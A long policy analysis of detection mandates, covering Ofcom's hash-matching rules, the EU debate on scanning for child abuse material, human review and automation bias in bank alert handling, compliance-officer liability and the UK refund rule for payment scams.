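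Ofcom (2026) told platforms in September that they should have hash matching in place by the 30th or prove that other means were equally effective at limiting the spread of these images. The maximum fine is 10% of worldwide annual revenue. Most compliance officers will install the recommended tool and be reasonably safe, rather than spend money on an alternative and hope that Ofcom accepts the evidence.

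Events since then suggest that platforms treat the recommendation as a requirement. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *UK Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom contacted 25 services it considered high-risk. Several began adopting StopNCII, the database Ofcom recommends, and several others blocked British users. On 26 October Ofcom opened investigations into two adult services, partly over whether they had used hash matching or any alternative. The services that blocked British users cut off lawful users too, much as a bank might close an account to avoid the cost of monitoring it.

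The Foundation for Information Policy Research, a British think tank, objected to this approach before the May decision. It wrote that nobody had established that upload filters prevent harm, and recommended that Ofcom regulate for outcomes rather than extend the use of approved technologies (FIPR, 2026). The objection is compatible with Ofcom's evidence, because hash matching can reliably find copies of listed images on the platforms that use it and still not reduce total harm if abusers make new images or move elsewhere. Regulating for outcomes is also difficult, because the illegal images that a platform failed to find are hard to count.

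#### Accuracy and review

StopNCII lets a victim create a hash on her own phone, so she never has to send the picture to anyone. This protects her privacy, but it means nobody checks what the picture shows. A politician could submit the hash of an embarrassing but decent photograph to keep it off the internet.

Ofcom's draft amendments therefore separate verified hashes, which someone confirmed when adding them to the list, from unverified ones. When an upload matches an unverified hash for the first time, the platform should review the picture. The platform may remove the picture at once after a later match, or after any match with a verified hash, if it is confident enough in the system. If the platform changes the settings of a perceptual system, the next match with an unverified hash counts as a first match.

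Under the code, platforms should also have wrong hashes removed from the list. If a perceptual match flags a harmless picture, a moderator can conclude from this that the listed hash is wrong only if she reasonably believes that the picture's hash matches it exactly. Otherwise, the software may have confused two different pictures.

Ofcom sets no minimum for precision or recall. A platform must strike an "appropriate balance" between them, considering how common the abuse is on its service, what share of flagged content is harmless, and how well it catches those errors. It must record its reasoning and review the balance at least every six months. This allows a small file-sharing service to use different settings from a social network. But two platforms could choose very different error rates and both comply, and a user whose picture was removed would have no published standard for judging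 the platform's error rate.

The amount of human review is just as flexible. Ofcom's *Draft Guidance on appropriate proportion of human review for intimate image abuse* (2026) asks for more review when a platform sets its software for high recall or uses unverified hashes, because both produce more false positives. It allows less review when the platform has high confidence in its results and waiting for a moderator would leave an abusive image online. It also asks platforms to consider whether a user would lose income or access to the service because of a mistake.

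The same guidance allows software to carry out even the first review of an unverified match, by judging whether the picture is intimate. That would expose the politician's trick, but it would not show whether the person in a genuine intimate picture had agreed to its publication, which determines whether sharing it was a crime. An adult performer could therefore lose lawful posts if a former partner submitted hashes of her work.

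A platform cannot measure missed cases by looking only at flagged ones, so the guidance suggests also examining user reports, complaints and samples of unflagged content. Banks can learn little from a random sample because crime is so rare, but platforms can learn from their users, who often report illegal images they come across.

#### Images that nobody has listed

On 16 November 2026, Ofcom recommended in *Online Safety* (2026) that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified child abuse images, which in practice means classifiers. It also extended hash matching for known child abuse images to more services and recommended hash matching for terrorist content.

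Martin (2026) reports in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the duty to look for new images falls on large platforms and covers only what users share publicly. The rules would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves them. A platform need not apply them where they would "materially compromise the security" of its service, but high costs alone do not exempt it.

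Ofcom had proposed automatic detection of fraud as well but dropped it, saying it had "a high degree of confidence" only in tools that detect child abuse images. That decision was sound given the evidence about context, since a fraudulent advertisement can look just like an honest one. But Ofcom plans to consult next spring on requiring proactive technology for a broader range of harms. Its confidence in hash matching for terrorist content is harder to understand, because a news report can contain the same footage as propaganda.

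The November rules also make mistakes more serious. As Martin explains, platforms must permanently ban adults whom they find sharing child abuse material, with exceptions for victims and possibly for people who promptly report an image they did not want. If these rules had applied to the father in San Francisco, he would have avoided a ban only if someone had corrected the classifier's error first. His photographs were in private storage, which the duty to search for new images does not cover, but the same thing could happen to a parent who posts a bath-time picture publicly.

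Platforms can't check messages in end-to-end encrypted groups against a list, because only the sender and recipients can read them. Ofcom's guidance allows platforms to judge the whole group instead, by signs such as its profile picture, its description or coded terms. Ofcom acknowledges that this "may interfere significantly with users' privacy". A member who has done nothing wrong could lose a group because of a name someone else chose.

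Section 121 of the Act goes further, giving Ofcom a separate power to order a company to use accredited software to find child abuse material, even in private messages. The software must first meet government accuracy standards, which came into force in September. By mid-November, Ofcom had not announced any accredited tool. According to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026), Ofcom advised the government to base accreditation on audits and rejected compulsory independent testing for now because of legal, technical and cost concerns.

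Independent tests are difficult here because a tester would need a large collection of images that are illegal to possess. But an audit that relies on a developer's own results may reveal little about how the tool performs on ordinary family photos. If Ofcom ever orders a company to scan private messages, its case will be weaker without an independent error rate.

### Scanning private messages in the EU

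EU lawmakers have argued since 2022 about whether to require online services to scan for child abuse. That year, the European Commission proposed letting courts or independent authorities issue detection orders to services, including encrypted ones, that had a significant risk of being used for child abuse. An order could cover known images, new images or grooming, in which an adult wins a child's trust in order to abuse them.

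Such an order would be a detection mandate in the strictest sense. *CSAM Regulation* (Pingen, 2025) describes the opposition to compulsory scanning for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) from researchers, privacy groups and several governments, who feared blanket surveillance of private communication. Denmark tried to revive the requirement when it chaired the Council, which represents the member states, but gave up in the autumn of 2025. On 26 November the Council agreed on a text without detection orders. Platforms would have to assess and reduce their risks, and the existing permission for voluntary scanning would become permanent.

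#### The gap in 2026

Platforms needed permission to scan messages for child abuse because the EU's ePrivacy Directive protects their confidentiality. A temporary law had exempted voluntary scanning since 2021. The Commission proposed extending it, but Parliament rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228 on 26 March 2026, and the exemption lapsed on 3 April.

*Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection* (2026), from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy, reports that the Council gave final approval to a replacement exemption on 23 July, nearly sixteen weeks later. It lasts until 3 April 2028 and, at Parliament's insistence, excludes messages protected by end-to-end encryption.

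During those weeks, a company that scanned European users' private messages for abuse could no longer rely on the exemption. The lapse did not affect scanning of public posts, because the confidentiality rule does not protect them.

An earlier lapse began in December 2020, when the directive started to cover online messaging services before the first exemption was ready. Facebook stopped scanning European messages, while Google, Microsoft and some others said they would continue. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body to which US companies must report abuse material they find, recorded a 58% fall in reports concerning the EU over 18 weeks.

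The fall shows that a few companies' voluntary decisions produced a large share of Europe's reports. The 58% figure does not measure how many useful leads police lost, because many reports concern copies of the same files. Facebook found that more than 90% of the material it reported in October and November 2020 was identical or similar to material it had reported before, and copies of six videos made up over half of it. The total counts all lost reports equally, although losing a report about a new victim matters far more than losing one about another copy of a widely shared video.

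#### How many reports are relevant

Some of the most detailed police figures on what happens to the reports come from Ireland. The Irish police received 4,192 referrals from the American centre in 2020, according to figures that the Irish Council for Civil Liberties obtained. Officers confirmed 852 of them (20%) as child abuse material and classed 471 (11%) as false positives. They considered 409 referrals actionable.

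Germany's Federal Criminal Police Office received 205,728 reports from the centre in 2024. It judged about 106,000 relevant under German criminal law and 99,375 (48%) not relevant.

These results are much worse than developers' claims for hash matching would suggest, but they measure something different. American companies report what may be illegal under US law, and some of it is legal in Germany. A picture can match the list correctly and still be useless to an investigator who can't identify the sender. The figures also combine private messages with public posts and stored files, and known images with new ones. They are therefore poor evidence of any one tool's error rate, though they are good evidence of the workload and of how many people the police examine without finding a crime.

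For grooming detection, the Commission's 2022 proposal relied on a figure from Microsoft, which it described as the tool's accuracy: 88%. The Commission explained that reviewers could exclude 12 of every 100 flagged conversations, so the figure measures the tool's precision, not its recall. Even at that precision, strangers would read 120,000 innocent conversations, some of them between teenagers, for every million flagged.

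#### Child protection and privacy

Supporters of scanning point out that victims can rarely protect themselves. A child being groomed may not recognise it or may be too frightened to report it, and the abuser and the people who trade pictures of the abuse won't report it either. Survivors also suffer each time a recording circulates. DCMS's *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), a British government announcement, quotes the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and lists such images, calling the prospect of stopping this circulation "a lifeline" for victims. Supporters would therefore accept a low share of useful reports if some of them led police to a child in danger.

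Privacy advocates object to the errors, but their main argument would apply even to a tool that made none. They argue that scanning searches everyone's messages without grounds for suspicion, and that a government that has compelled companies to look for one kind of content can later require them to look for others. For encrypted messages, the software would have to run on the user's own phone before encryption, a method called client-side scanning. Security researchers warn that this defeats the purpose of encryption. Apple announced such a system in 2021 and abandoned it the following year.

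Some of the disagreement is about a factual question, how accurate the scanning is. False matches can be very rare for known images, so the accuracy objection is fairly weak for them, but it is much stronger for new images and grooming. People can therefore consistently accept hash matching in chats and reject classifiers. The disagreement about searching without suspicion is a matter of principle, so better software won't settle it. Supporters can answer that email providers already scan messages for spam and viruses, but those filters don't report anyone to the police.

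One compromise is to scan only the messages of people or groups whom a court has reason to suspect. Parliament took roughly this position in 2023 and also excluded encrypted services. Targeted scanning would spare nearly all innocent users but, like the American requests to banks about named suspects, would find few offenders the police did not already know about.

The question remained open in May 2026. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a note on the fourth round of talks with Parliament, records that the Council's presidency was still considering "possible compromise solutions on detection". Even without the orders, scanning may not be fully voluntary. Under the Council's text, a high-risk service would have to show that it had reduced its risks and might have to help develop technology to reduce them. If national authorities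 come to regard scanning as the normal way to reduce risk, a service that doesn't scan will have to explain why, much as a large American bank would have to explain why it had no monitoring software.

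## Human review and who answers for the machine's decisions

Suppose the nurse's bank in Dublin freezes her account over the €9,500 transfer to her brother, and her rent payment fails. The transfer was lawful, so the freeze was a mistake. Five parties contributed to it, and each can point to another:

| Party | What it contributed | Whom it can point to |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | Required the bank to monitor payments | The bank, which chose the system |
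| Bank | Bought the software and decided how many analysts to hire | The regulator, which could have fined it for monitoring less |
| Software vendor | Supplied the model and its standard settings | The bank, which could have changed the settings |
| Analyst | Judged the alert suspicious | The bank, which gave her a high score to check and little time to check it |
| Compliance officer | Approved the freeze | The analyst, whose notes he relied on |

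All of these excuses are partly true. Lawmakers usually respond by requiring a person to review the software's recommendations. The review helps the nurse only if the reviewer can recognise a mistake and has a reason to correct it.

### When a score is itself the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under a literal reading, a firm could avoid the article by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed this loophole in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling.

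A woman failed to get a loan after SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. She wanted to know how the agency had calculated her score. According to the law firm TLT, SCHUFA argued that Article 22 did not apply to it because the bank had made the decision. But Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that many lenders automatically refuse anyone whose score is below a threshold, so it is hard to say where the decision takes place.

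The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant, carry out or end a contract. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, adds that the Court treated Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. Article 22 makes an exception for decisions authorised by law, so the ruling did not ban credit scores. The Court left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

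By the same reasoning, if the nurse's bank freezes nearly every account with a score above 60, the score is arguably the decision, even if an analyst signs each freeze. But from July 2027 the bank will be able to rely on the legal exception, because the EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation permits automated decisions in Article 76, *Processing of personal data* (2024), on three conditions:

- The system may use only data that the firm collected through its required checks on customers.
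- Decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out a one-off transaction for someone, or to make stricter or lighter checks need "meaningful human intervention".
- The customer may obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, "except in relation to a report" of suspicion.

The article does not define "meaningful". Its list of decisions that need human intervention covers closing the nurse's account but omits raising an alert, filing a report and delaying one payment by an existing customer.

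### What reviewers do with a machine's advice

The time analysts spend on each alert is hard to establish. *PixSim* (2026), a simulation of fraud in Brazil's instant-payment system, assumes a median of six minutes because its developers had no public source for the figure.

Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) ran one of the few experiments with professional payment reviewers, reported in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*. They worked with an online retailer whose software automatically approves most purchases and declines a few. Analysts check the uncertain ones, about 15% of which are fraudulent. Three of these analysts reviewed 500 past purchases under each condition.

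| What the analysts saw | Average time | Fraud caught | Honest purchases declined | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase details only | 79 seconds | 49% | 19% | 77% |
| Details and a fraud score | 51 seconds | 49% | 12% | 82% |
| Details, score and an explanation of the score | 58–67 seconds | 38–41% | 8–12% | 81–83% |

With the score, the analysts worked faster and declined fewer honest purchases, but they still missed half of the fraud. Some of the time saved came from referring fewer cases to a senior colleague. Practice may also account for part of the improvement, since the analysts saw only the bare details first and the score later. The explanations, which listed the features that most influenced the score, slowed the analysts down without clearly improving their decisions. Deliberately irrelevant explanations, based on details such as the last digits of an internet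 address, worked about as well, but the analysts felt surer of their decisions when they had real ones.

The experiment does not show whether the analysts improved on the software, because the software never decided these cases alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 medical trial that allows this comparison. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with access to a language model. Those with access scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Physicians therefore gained little from using the model, even though the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

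#### Automation bias

Other reviewers trust a machine too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as relying too heavily on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it. A reviewer may follow a wrong recommendation or overlook a problem because the system raised no alert.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 80% to 20%. Among the most experienced, it fell from 82% to 46%. The result shows that even experts can follow bad advice, though real products may make fewer mistakes than this simulated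 one.

The effort required also affects whether people correct an AI's mistakes. In an experiment with 2,784 people cited in the safety report, participants were less likely to make a correction when it took extra work. A bank would create the same problem if it made analysts write a justification for closing an alert but let them escalate one with a click.

These laboratory results may exaggerate automation bias in the workplace. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. All four tested experts on tasks that matched their jobs. Five of the other nine used online workers who knew little about the task and had no stake in it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also notes that most controlled studies of oversight use artificial tasks.

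Banks' figures also suggest that reviewers do not simply defer to the software. The large American banks surveyed in 2017 filed one report for every 25 alerts, so their reviewers dismissed most alerts. Without reviewers, those banks would have reported or blocked far more innocent people.

But a high rejection rate does not prove skill. Suppose 50 of 1,000 alerts are true. An analyst who closes 960 of them at random will escalate 40, including about two true ones. A skilled analyst might also escalate 40 but include 30 true ones. Both closed 96% of their alerts, so a manager who counts only closures cannot tell them apart.

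#### Ignoring good advice and absorbing bad advice

Reviewers can make both kinds of mistake in the same task. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues in which 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of applicants for loans or jobs. Their pay depended on how well an applicant they chose had performed. Some decided alone, some had advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and others had advice from one that favoured men and Germans.

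The professionals' oversight did not prevent discrimination. They followed the biased AI as often as the fair one. Without advice, they slightly favoured women, but with the biased AI's advice they favoured men. They also overrode both systems so often that they earned no more than people without advice, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. The researchers therefore concluded that the main problem was algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

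### Why it is safer to agree with an alert

A reviewer also has to consider what happens to her if she is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. When the case did not mention AI, just over 56% of jurors sided with the patient. When an AI had also missed the bleeding, 50% did. When the AI had found the bleeding and the radiologist had disagreed, nearly 75% sided with the patient.

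Members of the same team later ran an experiment with 282 mock jurors. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% blamed a radiologist who had read the scan only once, after the AI flagged it, and wrongly found nothing. Only 53% blamed the radiologist who had read the scan both before and after seeing the AI's result.

The jurors in these cases judged radiologists for missing something, not for ordering a needless second scan. A bank analyst has a similar reason to agree with an alert. If she clears a launderer, the bank's records show the alert, the score and her name, but she risks little by escalating the nurse's transfer, because the report is confidential. Courts can also punish a bank for doing too little. *Suspicious alerts in money laundering* examines a judgment that faulted Crédit Agricole for not investigating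 suspicious account activity enough and not following through with a report.

The Brown experiment also suggests a simple remedy. Jurors blamed the radiologist less when they learned how often the AI made mistakes. A bank could similarly record beside each alert how often alerts from the same rule turn out to be harmless, say 95 times in 100. An auditor who later read the file would see that closing the alert was normal practice.

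### The reviewer as safeguard and scapegoat

Legal requirements for human oversight may benefit the people who choose an automated system more than the people subject to its decisions. Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by software, fourteen emphasized human discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human input without defining it precisely.

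Green argues from experiments like those above that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies require. They accept bad recommendations, override good ones and sometimes add biases of their own. He concludes that requiring oversight can do harm, because it makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and legislators then stop asking whether anyone should use it.

One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, in which Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that the score is useless if it never changes a sentence, and that if it does, the judge's discretion has not removed the concerns about its accuracy.

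Human oversight can also shift the blame onto the people who use a system. Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief blamed poor detective work and said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed", although he had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The detectives had made a serious mistake, but the chief and the vendors had given them the system.

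*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this position after the part of a car that absorbs an impact to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system she barely controls, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct gauge for the water. The operators thought there was too much of it and shut off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error, even though managers had ignored earlier problems with the plant's filters and designers had left out the gauge.

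The analyst who handled the nurse's case could easily end up in the same position. If the freeze becomes public, the bank can retrain or dismiss the analyst without changing the threshold and workload that led to her mistake.

Green's argument needs some adjustment for detection mandates because he writes about public agencies that can decide not to use an algorithm, whereas a large bank has little choice. He would require an agency to justify the algorithm, show by experiment that its staff can oversee it, and get public approval before using it. Under a mandate, that burden should fall largely on the lawmakers and supervisors who require the monitoring. The EU would then have to show that bank analysts catch enough mistakes before it relied on human intervention to protect customers.

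Green does not propose simply removing the reviewers. That would be especially harmful in a bank where 95% of alerts are false, because every false alert would then affect a customer.

### When review improves decisions

Reviewers are most useful when they can get information the software lacks. The analyst can call the nurse and ask about the van. In Pennsylvania's Allegheny County, staff who screen reports of child neglect overrode many of a risk tool's errors, according to an evaluation that Green cites as an exception to the general pattern.

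Advice also helps more when a reviewer can check it. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether debt cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a court ruling against someone who has not responded. An AI assistant that cited evidence from the case documents raised their accuracy by 6% and cut their review time by more than 25%.

A clearer display does not always lead to better decisions by human reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested ways of showing people what an AI agent had done on their behalf. A new interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but their final decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

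Users' confidence in a tool is therefore a poor measure of whether it works, including in banking. In *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026), bank analysts praised AI-written summaries that helped them judge whether an alert about a possible money mule was plausible. Their praise shows that the summaries saved effort, but the analysts could still have cleared the wrong people.

Another method is to have reviewers form a view before they see the machine's output. Green considers this promising, and it resembles the double reading that mock jurors in the Penn State study judged more leniently. A bank could hide the score until the analyst had recorded her opinion, though it would probably lose some of the time savings that Amarasinghe and colleagues found.

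The reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to disagree. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. A specialist named de Vries told Thomson Reuters that employees can lose interest when a bank outsources customer checks or splits them among departments, because they feel they have no influence on the process.

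A bank can test whether its reviewers add anything by mixing 100 past cases with well-established outcomes, half of them criminal, into the normal queue. If the reviewers escalate 40 of the criminal cases and 10 of the harmless ones, they can tell the two apart. If they escalate 25 of each, they are doing no better than chance. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine called for the AI Act to require tests of human oversight. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

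### Why customers struggle to appeal

An appeal could correct mistakes that the first reviewer missed, but the nurse needs to know what she is appealing. American and EU laws forbid banks from telling a customer that they have reported her, because a real launderer could use the warning to move the money. The laws also protect banks from being sued over a report, although EU law does so only if the bank acted in good faith. Without this protection, banks might not report suspicions for fear of lawsuits.

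Each rule has a good reason, but together they prevent the nurse from discovering a mistaken report or claiming compensation for it. If the bank also reported the transfer, the exception in Article 76 gives the bank a reason to say little about the freeze.

The protection for reports may not cover the bank's other actions. The nurse can still complain to Ireland's financial ombudsman about the freeze, but she has to argue without knowing the bank's reasons. Green's general objection to such appeals also applies, since they put the burden on someone who has already been harmed and may have rent to pay.

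Secrecy also hurts the bank because it prevents corrections. A YouTube uploader can dispute a copyright claim because the platform tells her about it. The nurse doesn't know to send the bank a receipt for the van, so her transfer stays in the records as suspicious, and the bank may use it to train the next model.

Lawmakers could partly solve this by letting an independent examiner read reports in confidence and order a bank to correct its records. The examiner could also check a random sample of reports to find mistakes that customers don't know about and so can't complain about.

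### Making the compliance officer pay

Another way to stop people from blaming each other is to hold one person liable. New York requires a director or senior officer to sign an annual certification of a bank's monitoring system. Federal authorities went further in one case and made a compliance officer pay.

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, an American money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. In December 2014 FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on him, and federal prosecutors went to court to enforce it, according to the law firm Steptoe. FinCEN accused him of enabling a $128 million telemarketing fraud, as Bethencourt reports in *US Treasury Department Settles with Former MoneyGram Compliance Chief*. In May 2017 he settled for $250,000 and a three-year ban from compliance work at American money transmitters. Reuters called the case a test of the government's push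 to punish individuals for institutional failures in *Former MoneyGram executive settles closely watched U.S. money laundering case* (2017).

According to Mondaq's summary, Haider acknowledged three failures. He let outlets keep operating despite evidence that they were defrauding customers, and he did not create a policy for closing high-risk outlets. He also structured the compliance programme so that fraud reports did not reach the analysts responsible for filing suspicious activity reports.

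Haider fits Elish's description only in part. MoneyGram's sales division had resisted disciplining and dropping suspect agents, so he was not the only person responsible. But according to the law firm Sidley (2017), he admitted that he had directly supervised the fraud and anti-money-laundering departments and had the authority to introduce a policy for terminating outlets. The nurse's analyst has no such authority over the system she works with.

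Nobody appears to have measured how such penalties affect compliance officers' caution, but the reporting threshold from the "crying wolf" discussion can illustrate the risk. Suppose an officer believes that missing a launderer would carry a 10% chance of a personal fine of $250,000, an expected loss of $25,000. The bank pays for the report, and approving it takes her five minutes, worth perhaps $5. She will want to report any payment with more than a 0.02% chance of being criminal. The bank's own threshold was 0.1% when it expected a fine of $1 million, so she would report the nurse's case, at 0.05%, which the bank would have closed.

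Personal liability could also improve a compliance department. An officer who can say she might be fined personally has a stronger argument when the sales division wants to keep a fraudulent outlet or refuses to pay for more analysts. But capable people may avoid jobs at the firms that most need them, or accept only if the firm drops its riskier customers.

The effect probably depends on what the officer is liable for. Haider was penalised for serious defects in a programme he ran, not for misjudging one customer. An officer can protect herself against that liability by fixing the programme, whereas liability for each missed criminal would encourage her to report or drop any doubtful customer. But both kinds punish only failures to stop crime, so the officer who approved the nurse's freeze would still not be liable for the nurse's missed rent.

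## Making firms pay for fraud instead of prescribing the tool

Under the UK's refund rule for payment scams, the amount a firm pays depends directly on how much the victim lost, unlike the penalties on banks, platforms and compliance officers described so far. Since 7 October 2024, firms that let a scam through have had to refund most victims, but they can decide for themselves how to prevent further scams.

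The rule covers authorised push payment scams, in which a fraudster persuades someone to send a bank transfer. Suppose the nurse's brother, who lives in Leeds, transfers £8,000 for a van that doesn't exist. His bank must normally refund him within five business days. It may deduct up to £100, and it recovers half of the refund from the bank that held the fraudster's account. If his bank deducts the full £100, each bank pays £3,950.

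Firms don't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim. They may also refuse to refund a customer who took too little care, for instance by ignoring a warning, unless the customer was too vulnerable to protect himself from the scam. The rule excludes transfers abroad, payments to crypto exchanges and ordinary disputes with sellers, such as a buyer's complaint that a van's engine has failed.

Many banks already refunded victims under a voluntary code. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), members of the code refunded 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while other firms refunded 17%. The new rule therefore affected firms outside the code most. It also greatly affected receiving banks, which had generally paid nothing even though a scammer needs an account to collect the money.

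### How a refund changes the threshold

Under the refund rule, the bank's share of the refund takes the place of the expected fine, F, in the threshold c ÷ F, and c becomes the cost of checking a payment. Suppose it costs a bank £20 in staff time and lost goodwill to delay a payment and telephone the customer, and the call always exposes a scam. Leaving out the £100 deduction, the thresholds are:

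| Payment | Sending bank's share of a refund | Chance of fraud above which a call saves money |
|---|---|---|
| £400 | £200 | 10% |
| £8,000 | £4,000 | 0.5% |
| £80,000 | £40,000 | 0.05% |

A bank that expected a £1 million fine for every missed scam would call the customer about any payment with more than a 0.002% chance of fraud, whatever its size. If it had to refund victims instead, it would concentrate on the payments where customers could lose most.

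Banks that must refund scam victims still raise false alarms. At the 0.5% threshold, the bank makes 200 calls to stop one scam, and the other 199 interrupt lawful payments. The calls cost £4,000, which is what the bank saves on the refund.

The bank also has a reason not to interrupt too many payments, because customers like the brother notice and can complain or move to another bank. A customer whose bank secretly reports her doesn't know that anything happened. But the bank counts only its own losses, so if the delay lets someone else buy the van and the brother pays £500 more for another, the £500 matters to the bank only if he leaves.

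Splitting the refund weakens the sending bank's incentive to prevent fraud. If that bank had to pay the full £8,000, it would call whenever the chance of fraud exceeded 0.25%. But splitting the refund also gives the receiving bank a reason to act, and it may see signs of fraud that the sending bank cannot, such as a new account that takes in eight large transfers and is empty by evening.

Refund claims also show banks which payments they misjudged, so fraud models have much better labels to learn from than money laundering models do.

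### What happened in the first year

The UK's Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule for ordinary bank transfers, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to do the evaluation. The evaluators obtained monthly data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers. They also surveyed firms and held 25 interviews.

They compared scams from April to December 2023 with scams in the year after the rule began. They left out the months in between because firms already knew the rule was coming. To measure losses, they counted only scams that victims reported within six months. Otherwise, recent scams would have looked rarer because some victims had not yet noticed them.

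After adjusting for a yearly peak in the summer, the evaluators estimated that losses were 21% lower, or £73 million a year.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments per month | 39,600 | 34,700 |
| Losses per £1 million transferred | £181 | £116 |
| Share of losses that firms refunded | 54% | 65% |

Losses per £1 million sent fell by 36%, more than total losses did, because people were sending more money. The number of scam payments rose again in spring and summer 2025, mainly through scams involving smaller sums, such as fake sales.

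UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported a rise in scam claims in 2025. The two results are compatible because UK Finance counts a scam when a firm closes the claim, so many of the investment scams in its 2025 figures probably took place before the refund rule began.

#### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to every firm at once, so the evaluators had no control group. Other measures changed at about the same time. Regulators extended a service that checks whether an account belongs to the intended recipient. A law that took effect on 30 October 2024 gave firms more time to hold suspicious payments, according to the evaluation's technical report, also by Frontier Economics.

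The best evidence that the rule mattered is that losses fell most at the firms with the worst fraud rates, which had the most to lose from refunds. The five firms whose accounts had received the most scam money, relative to their total payments, cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut it by no more than 23%, and some did not cut it at all. The pattern was similar for firms whose customers had sent the most money to scammers.

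But it might have happened anyway. A firm with an unusually bad 2023 would probably have improved somewhat by 2025, and a firm with poor controls can make cheap improvements that a careful firm made years ago. Supervisors were also pressing firms about the accounts criminals use to collect money.

The interviews help separate these explanations. One firm that had not joined the voluntary code said the prospect of having to refund victims led its chief executive to review its fraud controls, and called the rule "the main driver behind the investment". It bought machine-learning models, began holding risky payments and improved its warnings. Its losses were about half what it had forecast. Firms that already refunded victims mostly said the rule sped up work they had planned. Managers have a reason to tell a regulator's consultants that they responded well, but these answers fit the differences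 in the data. The rule probably caused part of the fall, though nobody can say how much.

Most firms responded with more software, although the rule did not require any. They most often reported stronger monitoring and customer profiling, and 12 of the 23 used outside suppliers. They also trained specialist staff to talk to customers under a scammer's influence, which a rule about monitoring software might not have encouraged.

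#### Costs and benefits

Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, mostly on detection and prevention, according to estimates scaled up from 17 firms' answers. The figures imply that comparable losses fell from about £350 million a year to £275 million. Firms refunded 54% of the first sum and 65% of the second, so their total refunds hardly changed. Customers therefore received nearly all the benefit of the fall in fraud, while firms paid for the controls.

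The evaluators' estimate of the net benefit depends on what they include:

| | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Extra costs to firms | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Late-reported scams, if they fell as much as the others | 18 |
| Rise in scams that send money abroad, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit with both additions** | **−4 to 8** |

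Scammers may have moved to payments the rule does not cover. Losses from scams involving foreign accounts were fairly stable from 2020 to 2023, then rose by £39 million, from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Losses through crypto exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million over the same two years, but they were already growing before the rule, and the evaluators' main figures include many of them.

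Frontier Economics still considers a positive net benefit likely, because scams would probably have increased without the rule as fraudsters adopted AI tools. That is plausible but unproven. The calculation omits the benefit of reducing distress, which can be severe even for victims who get their money back. It also omits the cost of delays to honest customers, which the regulator had earlier put at £6 million to £25 million a year. Subtracting that cost from the first net benefit would leave between −£8 million and £23 million.

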